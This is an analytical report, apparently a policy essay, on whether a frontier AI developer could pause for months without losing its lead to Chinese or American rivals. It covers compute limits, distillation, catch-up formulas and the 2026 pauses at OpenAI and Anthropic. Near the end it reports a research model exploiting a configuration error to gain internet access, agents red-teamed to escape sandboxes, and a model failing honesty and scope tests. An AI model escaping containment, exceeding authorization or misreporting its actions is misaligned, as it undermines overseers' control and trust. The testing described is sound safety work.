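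In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well extra thinking can replace extra compute. The result depended on how they modelled research. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, labour and compute were strong complements, which means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. If that version is right, automated AI researchers alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. They might if small experiments are a good enough guide to what works in large models. Data from four companies are too limited to establish which is the case.

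A leader may also need more compute to benefit from what its researchers find. Some algorithms help a great deal in very large training runs but hardly at all in small ones. A developer could therefore have many excellent ideas that it cannot fully use until it has more chips. Stopping its research for three months would then set it back less than one might expect, as long as it kept acquiring chips.

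Uneven progress could produce a short burst of rapid gains. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers make one of them a hundred times as efficient. Total compute falls by only about half, because the other stage needs as much as before. Some processes can also improve only so far. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts growth spurts. A leader might pull far ahead during one, then lose most of that lead when its rival goes through the same spurt a few months later.

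The October 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* analyzes a similar problem mathematically. AI can increase research capacity by becoming cheaper to run, which allows more copies, or by taking over tasks that only humans could do before. In the long run, the slower of these two processes limits how fast research capacity grows. Running ten times as many copies of a model doesn't help much if they all have to wait for a person to choose the next experiment. An intelligence explosion requires the slower process to be fast enough to outweigh both duplicated effort and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

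Data could be another limit. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, and AI research has some of the same advantages. But biology often requires slow and expensive real-world experiments.

An acceleration might therefore be narrow. A leader's models could improve much faster at finding software vulnerabilities while improving at the usual pace in medicine or military planning. That could be dangerous, but it would not give the leader the broad superiority needed for control.

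### More automation than acceleration

The share of research that AI does has risen much faster than the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. But METR found Anthropic's models improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before, and Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration in frontier models overall.

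These figures are more consistent than they look. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. People also use AI for much of the remaining work, so the true effect could be larger, but the parts that AI does badly still take up most of the time. If the automated share rose to 90% and the rest did not speed up, research would go ten times as fast. Progress could therefore accelerate abruptly after a long period in which automation seemed to make little difference.

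Naam takes the slow growth he sees in OpenAI's real research tasks as a sign that no explosion is under way. The figures above fit that view, but they also fit the early stage of an explosion. Gan's takeoff starts slowly too, and someone who saw only the early part of the curve could easily mistake it for steady progress.

Forecasts have varied as widely as the estimates. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, a measure of AI progress that adjusts computing power for better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an unusually good record, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. His forecast is not directly comparable with the other two, because full automation need not speed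 up progress if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

### Starting from the leader's own model

Even strong feedback might not lock in America's lead over China, though some people expect self-improvement to do so. Suppose an American company's model builds a better model, which builds a third that is better still. If a Chinese company gets hold of the third model, it can build a fourth without having paid for the first three. It would then be level with the leader, or ahead if the leader had paused.

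Automation makes such a theft more valuable. A thief who copies a model today does not get the people who know how to improve it, but a model that fully automates AI research would do most of their work. The American company might also help its rival by selling access to a model good enough to do AI research. It could forbid customers to use the model that way, but the ban might be hard to enforce.

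The leading company could protect its lead by keeping its best models in-house and selling weaker ones, or by selling too little access for anyone to run a large research programme. Either choice would reduce its revenue, and therefore perhaps its compute. It would still have to stop spies from stealing the model.

A project that stole a perfect copy of the leader's AI would still advance more slowly if it had less compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches top human researchers, a leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, assuming the AI takes as much compute to run as today's models. A thief could run only as many as its own chips allow. If America has nine times as much compute as China, as Parrack estimates, and both devote the same share of it to research, then in Gan's standard case the Chinese project would advance a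 third as fast from the same starting point. The theft would erase the American lead, but a new one would start to open at once unless China could also steal the next model.

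## How fast a laggard catches a leader that stops

A laggard that cannot steal the leader's best model has to build its own. How long that takes depends on how far behind it is and how much it can learn from the leader. Researchers have measured China's lag at anywhere from about six weeks to 14 months.

### Measured lags

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released so far and calculates how long it has been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was longest in the spring of 2024, because no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. At the end of the period, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

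A lag measured this way usually grows by a day every day until the laggard releases something better and then drops suddenly. Because one release can change the lag by months, the average is a better guide than any single measurement.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American models are closed. We can therefore learn much about China by comparing open and closed models. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's time horizons in September 2026. It found that open models reached horizons of 8 to 12 hours about 4.4 months after closed ones. Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by about four months.

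Mozilla also found that the horizons of open models were doubling every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But this projection deserves little weight because METR has few tasks as long as the projected horizons. Mozilla also campaigns for open models. The best open models need a lot of hardware, and the best one that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top model on a widely cited index, a larger gap than a four-month lag would suggest.

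The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in a narrower field, hacking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that in July 2026 AISI judged two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to be level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, AISI gave the models single tasks, such as finding security flaws and analysing encryption, and tested whether they could carry out longer attacks by themselves.

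The lag of up to nine months that some reports gave for China in November 2026 is a projection. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* starts from a gap of three to six months and estimates that it could grow to nine if American companies stop distillation. In the most recent measurement the article cites, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so the lag may have grown.

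### Why some measures show almost no gap

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". Part of its evidence came from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 39 points, or 2.7%, ahead of China's Dola-Seed 2.0.

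The 2.7% figure means very little, because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce it to 1.6% without making any model better or worse. The 39-point gap is more informative. By the usual formula for such ratings, it means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023, when the American lead was more than 300 points, they would have preferred it at least 85% of the time. Chinese models have become much more competitive at answering the questions people bring to Arena, but a model can please most users and still be months behind on difficult work.

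The estimated lag of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, depends heavily on the test. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found it about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary estimate of its Epoch score. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and tasks in which the model acts as an agent, while Epoch's index accounts for how hard each test is. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below an OpenAI model that was seven months old.

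Hard tests are probably the better guide to who will automate AI research first, but Kimi K3 makes even that less clear. It matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at writing code that makes chips run efficiently, which lets researchers run more experiments.

All these lags are measured from public release, which hides part of the American lead. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk thinks American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds about two months to Epoch's estimate of the lead, which would make it about nine months. A leader that pauses therefore probably has somewhat more time than these lags indicate.

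Neither correction turns a lag into a catch-up time, because a lag measures how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. scaling01 also estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. On the same index, the trend put the Chinese lag at six months. The two numbers can differ a lot when the leader has just made a large jump, as Anthropic had. The 11-month estimate also assumes that American companies keep releasing models that Chinese companies can learn from, so catching a leader that had stopped might take longer.

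### Chips as a cause of the lag

Most explanations of China's lag begin with compute. *Why America Wins*, which AI Futures Project wrote to defend its *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that in 2024 America had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts America's share of the world's high-end capacity at 74%.

National compute totals can mislead because individual companies train the models. AI Futures Project put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. If China gathered most of its chips into one project, that project might have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company. China could therefore reduce its disadvantage considerably without getting more chips.

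China makes few advanced chips itself. America produces about 50 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. China also lacks the very fast memory that AI chips need. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next chip will do 2 petaflops (thousand trillion calculations a second) at low precision, while Nvidia's Rubin does 50.

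Chinese companies make up for this mostly with American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. In 2026 these companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. Smugglers moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of better chips. The largest source is renting chips abroad. American rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies, but did not stop those companies from renting them in other countries. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model.

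Enforcement can reduce this supply. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The US Commerce Department has since also tightened the rules on renting. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, while data centres in the region had spare capacity. China's lag when an American leader stops therefore depends partly on what the US government did about chips in the preceding year or two.

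### What laggards learn from the leader

China is less far behind than the compute gap alone would predict. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the top American companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese companies make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which leaves a lag close to the one Epoch measured. ChinaTalk, which recounts the estimate, calls the evidence for the 6.5-month figure useful but scarce. Some of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments with distillation.

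80,000 Hours compares the benefit to having four times as many chips, which follows from IFP's numbers. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, each worth about three and a quarter months, so 6.5 months is equivalent to two doublings, or four times as much compute.

Distillation saves so much because a laggard can train on the leader's finished answers and skip most of the failed attempts it took to produce them. Leading companies train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that work. American companies now use more than half their compute for this and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

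In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that a strong model can teach a weak one with relatively little data, but not that the student can match a frontier teacher, which would require far more data.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which the White House had already accused mostly Chinese groups of copying American models on an industrial scale. But distillation does not replace chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the result depends partly on how much compute the copier has for training the new model.

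Some people think the effect of distillation is exaggerated. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but thinks they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. By contrast, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that China's gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. These are all inferences that could not be tested before the autumn of 2026, because no one had seriously tried to cut Chinese companies off from frontier models' outputs.

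Laggards also learn which methods are worth trying. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, everyone else could work directly on building them. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that even a rival that knew the recipe on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would be moving ahead in the meantime. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what works. Epoch AI doubts that learning from others in this way could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

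Waiting saves a laggard money on training environments (simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks) as well as on data. ChinaTalk imagines two identical companies, one of which waits a few months and buys the same environments for a tenth of the price. The company that waits gets the same training results and can spend the savings on something else. ChinaTalk thinks such savings, along with stolen secrets and research gossip, bring the total benefit of following to somewhat more than 6.5 months for Chinese companies.

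ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported that one of his reasons was that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance get ahead. He may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

### Holding back releases or cutting research

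If following American companies saves China half a year or more, an American slowdown would slow China too. The size of the effect depends on what the American companies slow down, and ChinaTalk considers two possibilities.

In one kind of slowdown, companies continue their research at full speed but hold each new model back longer to test it for safety before release. Suppose learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months. Chinese companies then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change, and America's true lead might even grow.

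The public would see a much smaller lead. If the true lead is nine months and two of them are hidden, the visible lead is seven. Hiding another six months would cut it to one, at least until Chinese progress slowed. A politician who judged the race by public leaderboards would think America had almost lost it. ChinaTalk's reasoning also works less well for secrets that leak through spies, hiring or conversation, since these can get out before a model goes on sale.

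In the other case, the government limits what goes into research, such as compute or the use of AI as a researcher. ChinaTalk expects America would then lose a good part of its lead, though probably not all of it, because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last. If a doubling of compute is worth three and a quarter months, as IFP's numbers suggest, halving American research compute would eventually shorten the lead by roughly that much. Cutting it to a tenth would shorten the lead by nearly 11 months, to about two months, even if China copied nothing.

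A partial shutdown that leaves the suspect model on sale stops the leader's research but still lets rivals distil from the model. Withdrawing the model would slow rivals down but cost the leader revenue.

### New defences against copying

In the autumn of 2026 American companies began to make distillation much harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which had been the most valuable part for copiers, and have moved to close a loophole, found in August, that exposed it. In OpenAI's tests, hired attackers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%, according to ChinaTalk. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its model refuses to answer. It says early evidence shows that distillers collect 90–99% less data, and that it might lose 5–7% of its revenue as a result, according to Hindustan Times.

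Anthropic expects attackers to get around these measures. Chinese resellers already offer access to Claude through computers abroad, and some also sell their customers' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions.

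Hiding a model's reasoning protects its programming skill least. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer can see every step. Copiers can train on those steps, run the code to check that it works and then add reinforcement learning. Software was the main target of several of the campaigns Anthropic has reported, and in ChinaTalk's view it is the field in which China has copied most and come closest to catching up. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so a short lead in it might be worth more than a short lead in any other skill.

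Cutting the data copiers collect by 99% might not cut what they learn by 99%, since they can choose their questions more carefully and reuse what they already have. Even perfect defences could not widen the lag by more than one month per month, which is how fast it grows when the laggard makes no progress at all. Widening it from IFP's 6.5 months to its 13 would take at least half a year, and probably much longer, so a leader that wants a bigger lead before it pauses has to start well in advance.

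### Gan's catch-up formula

Gan has worked out how much longer than its lag a laggard would need to catch a leader that had stopped. He divides the laggard's progress into its own research, at speed *a*, and diffusion, which closes a fixed share *δ* of the capability gap *G* each month:

laggard's speed = *a* + *δ* × *G*.

As the gap narrows after the leader stops, the diffusion term shrinks towards zero, so the laggard has to close the last part of the gap almost entirely through its own research.

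Let *u* be diffusion divided by the laggard's own research at the moment of the halt, that is, *δ* × *G* ÷ *a*. If the laggard had been keeping pace with the leader until then,

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*.

With *u* at 3.9, the ratio is 4.9 × 1.59 ÷ 3.9, or 2.0, so a six-month lag takes about 12 months to close. With no diffusion, the ratio is 1 and the same lag takes six months to close.

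The 12-month figure is a judgement that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, along with the group's estimate of a four-to-eight-month lead. Gan then solved for the value of *u* that makes the two consistent. The table shows what the 12-month figure implies for different lags, and how that figure changes if diffusion provides only half of the laggard's progress (*u* = 1).

| Lag | *u* needed for a 12-month catch-up | Share of progress from diffusion | Catch-up time if that share were half |
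|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 5.5 months |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 8.3 months |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 11.1 months |

If America is only four months ahead but could stop for a year without being caught, Chinese companies must make almost no progress on their own. That is hard to reconcile with their record of original work on making models efficient. If Beren is right that distillation matters much less than people think, catching up would not take much longer than the lag, unless Chinese companies rely heavily on other kinds of copying.

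The outcome of a three-month stop depends much less on all this. With *u* at 3.9 and a six-month lag, the laggard closes about 41% of the gap in three months and needs another nine months to close the rest. With no diffusion, it closes half the gap in that time.

Gan also has a version that uses his model of the leader's progress, in which compute grows. In the table below, the laggard starts six months behind. The middle column shows how much of the leader's compute would be needed to produce the laggard's own research. In every row but the last, the laggard was keeping pace with the leader before the halt.

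| Share of laggard's progress from diffusion | Compute equivalent to its own research | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1.7% of the leader's | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 100% | 4.4 months |

Catching up takes 12 months only if the laggard's own research is worth what the leader could do with less than a fiftieth of the leader's compute. China has about a sixteenth of America's compute by IFP's estimate and a ninth by Parrack's. If its own research is as good as that compute allows, the table suggests it would catch up in roughly eight to nine and a half months. That is still longer than the lag, but a leader that counted on having a full year would lose first place.

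For a laggard that copies nothing after the halt, Gan gives an equation for the catch-up time *T* in months:

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + (1 − 2^(−*L*/12)) ÷ *κ*.

*L* is the lag, and *κ* is the laggard's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. In this model, quadrupling compute only doubles research speed, so a laggard with a sixteenth of the leader's compute has a *κ* of a quarter. With a six-month lag, *T* is about 13 months. Cutting off all copying at the moment of the halt would therefore gain the leader about four months.

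Partial measures delay the laggard less. In the 12-month case, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and cutting the laggard's own research speed by a quarter, as tighter chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.5 months.

### A leader that slows down instead

A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it moves at least as fast as the laggard's own research. This is Gan's overtaking threshold. If the leader's speed is *v*, the capability gap drifts towards

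(*v* − *a*) ÷ *δ*.

When *v* is greater than *a*, this is positive and the laggard never catches up. When *v* is less than *a*, the laggard eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes takeoff first.

With *u* at 3.9, the laggard's own research provides about a fifth of its speed, so the leader could slow to a fifth of its old pace and stay ahead. If diffusion provided only half of the laggard's progress, the leader would need to keep at least half its old pace.

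A leader that slows down may keep first place, but it reduces how long it could stop later. Suppose a leader with a six-month lead slows to half speed, again with *u* at 3.9. The gap shrinks towards 37% of its original size, and the longest the leader could halt completely without being overtaken falls from 12 months towards just under seven.

The threshold also shows how much research compute a leader needs. In the version with growing compute, Gan finds that a leader that normally spends half its compute on capability research can cut that share to about 0.86% without ever being overtaken. At 0.5%, the laggard passes it after about 20 months. But the 0.86% figure assumes the very weak laggard in the first row of the table. If China's own research produces as much as a sixteenth of America's compute would, the minimum share is about 3%, and if it produces as much as a ninth would, the minimum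 is 5.6%. AI Futures Project's illustrative limit of 5% lies between these two minimums, so whether America could keep its lead under that rule may depend on whose estimate of China's compute is right.

### When the rival is American

Most of what slows China down would not slow an American rival. The top American companies can all buy the best chips, and they learn one another's methods quickly. AI Futures Project says companies constantly hire their competitors' best researchers and ask them for technical secrets. They can also learn a lot by talking to a rival's model or reading the papers published about it. The group thinks this is why all the big companies, American and Chinese, are within about a year of one another. Strict secrecy might slow the leaks, but it might also drive researchers to quit.

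An American rival does much more of its own research, so it would not slow down much when the leader stopped. In Gan's model, a rival with as much compute as the leader closes a six-month lag in 4.4 months without copying anything. It takes less than six months because it makes the same progress with more chips than the leader had six months earlier. By the same equation, a rival two months behind would catch up in about 1.8 months. The top American companies are often less than two months apart.

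If the leading American company shut down for three months, it would therefore probably lose first place to another American company. If all the American companies stopped for three months, then by nearly every estimate here, China would still be behind. But a shutdown would slow China only if the whole frontier stopped, because if only one company stopped, Chinese developers could keep distilling its American competitors' models.

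## What being first is worth to a company, and what the stops of 2026 cost

A company that shuts down for three months and loses first place also loses whatever it was earning from being first. Business researchers studied the value of being first long before the AI industry existed, mostly in markets such as coffee and razors. Some evidence now comes from AI too, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work more than once in 2026.

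### How being first pays, and how coming second pays

*First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) gives the classic account. The first company in a market can stay ahead in technology because it has had longer to learn. It can also secure scarce assets before anyone else wants them, and its customers may stay to avoid the trouble and expense of switching.

All of this could apply to AI. The leader can learn from its customers' requests. The scarcest asset is compute, which a company can book years ahead. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to computing infrastructure, in contracts running as late as 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. Customers who have built software around one model have to retest that software before switching to another.

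Sales also pay for chips. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, or 55% of its revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A year earlier it had spent twice its revenue, and investors covered the difference.

A good reputation also helps a company hire, and a company can have one without being first. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew the company for some responsible practice, so a pause might make hiring easier.

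Montgomery and Lieberman also listed four advantages of coming later. A follower can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, and it can wait to see which technology works and what customers will buy. A new technology may give it a way in, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of freeze-dried coffee. Maxwell House created the market with Maxim, but Nestlé's Taster's Choice overtook it with better positioning. Gillette overtook Star, the pioneer in razors, by continuing to innovate.

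Most earlier researchers had found that pioneers keep large market shares. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that this finding was partly a result of how those researchers had collected their data. The earlier researchers had left out pioneers that no longer existed, and had relied on one person at each company to say whether it had been first. Someone at a large, successful company may well believe that it started the market when it didn't.

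Golder and Tellis studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using accounts written at the time each market began. They found that 47% of the pioneers had failed and that the average pioneer had a market share of 10%, much lower than in earlier studies.

They found that early leaders, companies that were ahead once a market had begun to grow, did far better than the pioneers. Early leaders had entered an average of 13 years later, rarely failed, and had almost three times the pioneers' market share, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. The comparison is biased in their favor, since a company counts as an early leader only if it has already done well. It does show that a head start of many years often fails to last, but not that waiting 13 years is a good plan. Tellis thought that persistence and a willingness to invest mattered more than being first.

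Lieberman himself became arguably the field's most outspoken sceptic about the advantages of being first, according to UCLA Anderson Review, though he has never published an empirical study of the question.

By the standards of this research, two AI companies that launch three months apart count as having entered the market at the same time. Three months matters more in AI than in coffee, because a model can be out of date within a year. But if a lead of years protects a company so poorly, a lead of months would need some unusual mechanism to make it permanent, and the obvious candidate is automated AI research.

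### How easily customers leave

If customers can switch easily, a company that falls behind for three months may lose many of them, but it can win them back when it catches up. If switching is hard, it will lose fewer customers, but they may never return.

Anthropic mostly charges by use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so many customers can cut their spending by using its models less. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and losing even one of them would hurt its business.

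The US Department of War has shown how fast a very large customer can leave. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, about three months after breaking with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models. It had political reasons to hurry and to boast about its progress, but it is also an enormous bureaucracy, and many companies could probably move faster.

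Anthropic's other customers have mostly stayed and spent more. Those it had in September 2025 were together spending about nine times as much a year later, even after accounting for the ones who left or cut back. Anthropic's models were among the best available during that time, so this growth is a poor guide to what customers would do if Anthropic fell behind.

### Seven weeks at the top

First place changes hands often in AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee of how long each model held the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led for about a year. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and the summer of 2026. The median leader spent about seven weeks on top. The longest stay after GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a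 little over three months.

At that rate, a company that stopped for three months would miss about two changes of leader. If it was first when it stopped, it would almost certainly not be first when it came back, though the company that replaced it would probably not stay first for long either.

Companies stay in the lead longer than single models do, because a company's new model sometimes overtakes its own leading model. This happened at OpenAI in late 2024, when o1 took the lead from o1-mini. The count includes only released models.

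The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, takes the narrowing gap on the index as a sign that AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. He cites a calculation that the best model's edge over the rest shrank from 26% to 6%. Those percentages mean little, because the index has no natural zero. The rapid turnover is better evidence for his conclusion, at least for now.

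### OpenAI's head start and Anthropic's rise

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and had the best model in the world for the next year. Anthropic's revenue still grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

People often compare AI companies by annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. In May 2026 the company put it at $47 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Reuters, citing a single unnamed source, put it above $65 billion by the end of July.

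OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. Both companies filed confidentially to go public, but only Anthropic has since published its accounts (PitchBook, 2026). Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion in late September. Anthropic's third-quarter sales were equivalent to $68 billion a year. If the Axios figure is right and the companies count revenue in similar ways, Anthropic had roughly caught up with OpenAI, which had once seemed far ahead.

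OpenAI's early start did not keep customers away from Anthropic. Having the best model may still be worth a lot, because Anthropic grew while its own models were often at or near the top. Customers seem to care much more about which model is good now than about which company came first. If so, a company that falls behind loses sales while it is behind, but far fewer after it catches up.

Anthropic's third quarter fits this reading. The figures below come from its filings, as reported by Financial Express and by Shetti and Basil in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*, except for the last column and first-quarter revenue, which are calculated from the others by subtraction.

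| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi blames the slowdown mainly on the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, some worried about how long Anthropic kept data from Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up after Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which he thought was clearly the best model available.

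Price cuts explain some of the slowdown. New model pricing and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Without them, growth would have been about 52%, still far below the previous quarter's 144%. The slowdown looks smaller in dollars, since Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue after adding $6.8 billion the quarter before.

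### What the companies stopped

The stops of 2026 differed in what they covered, and none was a complete halt.

| Stop | What stopped | What went on | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by government order | Sales of older models | 18 or 19 days |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training environments and some hacking tests | Other training, sales | Several weeks |
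| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | Other training, sales | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Sales | Until 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, October | The release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, work on its successor | Until GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model, and general release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models, research | At least six weeks for the training |

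### OpenAI's pauses

*OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in the summer after finding safety risks in Astra, its next model. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Six days is very little time to train and test a model, so the longer hold probably delayed later models more than Astra. Astra was good enough to hurt Anthropic, if Zvi is right about the third quarter, and its reception gave no sign that OpenAI had just paused training.

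Later in September OpenAI stopped training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while other accounts give 20 September. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so the pause lasted at most 11 days if the later date is right, and could have lasted four weeks if the earlier one is.

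OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. The agents also led OpenAI to an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. When training resumed, OpenAI no longer allowed its most advanced models to reach the internet, which could make some kinds of training harder long after the pause ended.

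OpenAI also called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized it to do, or at telling them what it had done.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, days before Anthropic sold its first shares to the public. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned for a new model, depending on the intended date. They may also have got a better one. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost.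 That was OpenAI's own claim, but independent indexes also put the two companies' best models close together that month.

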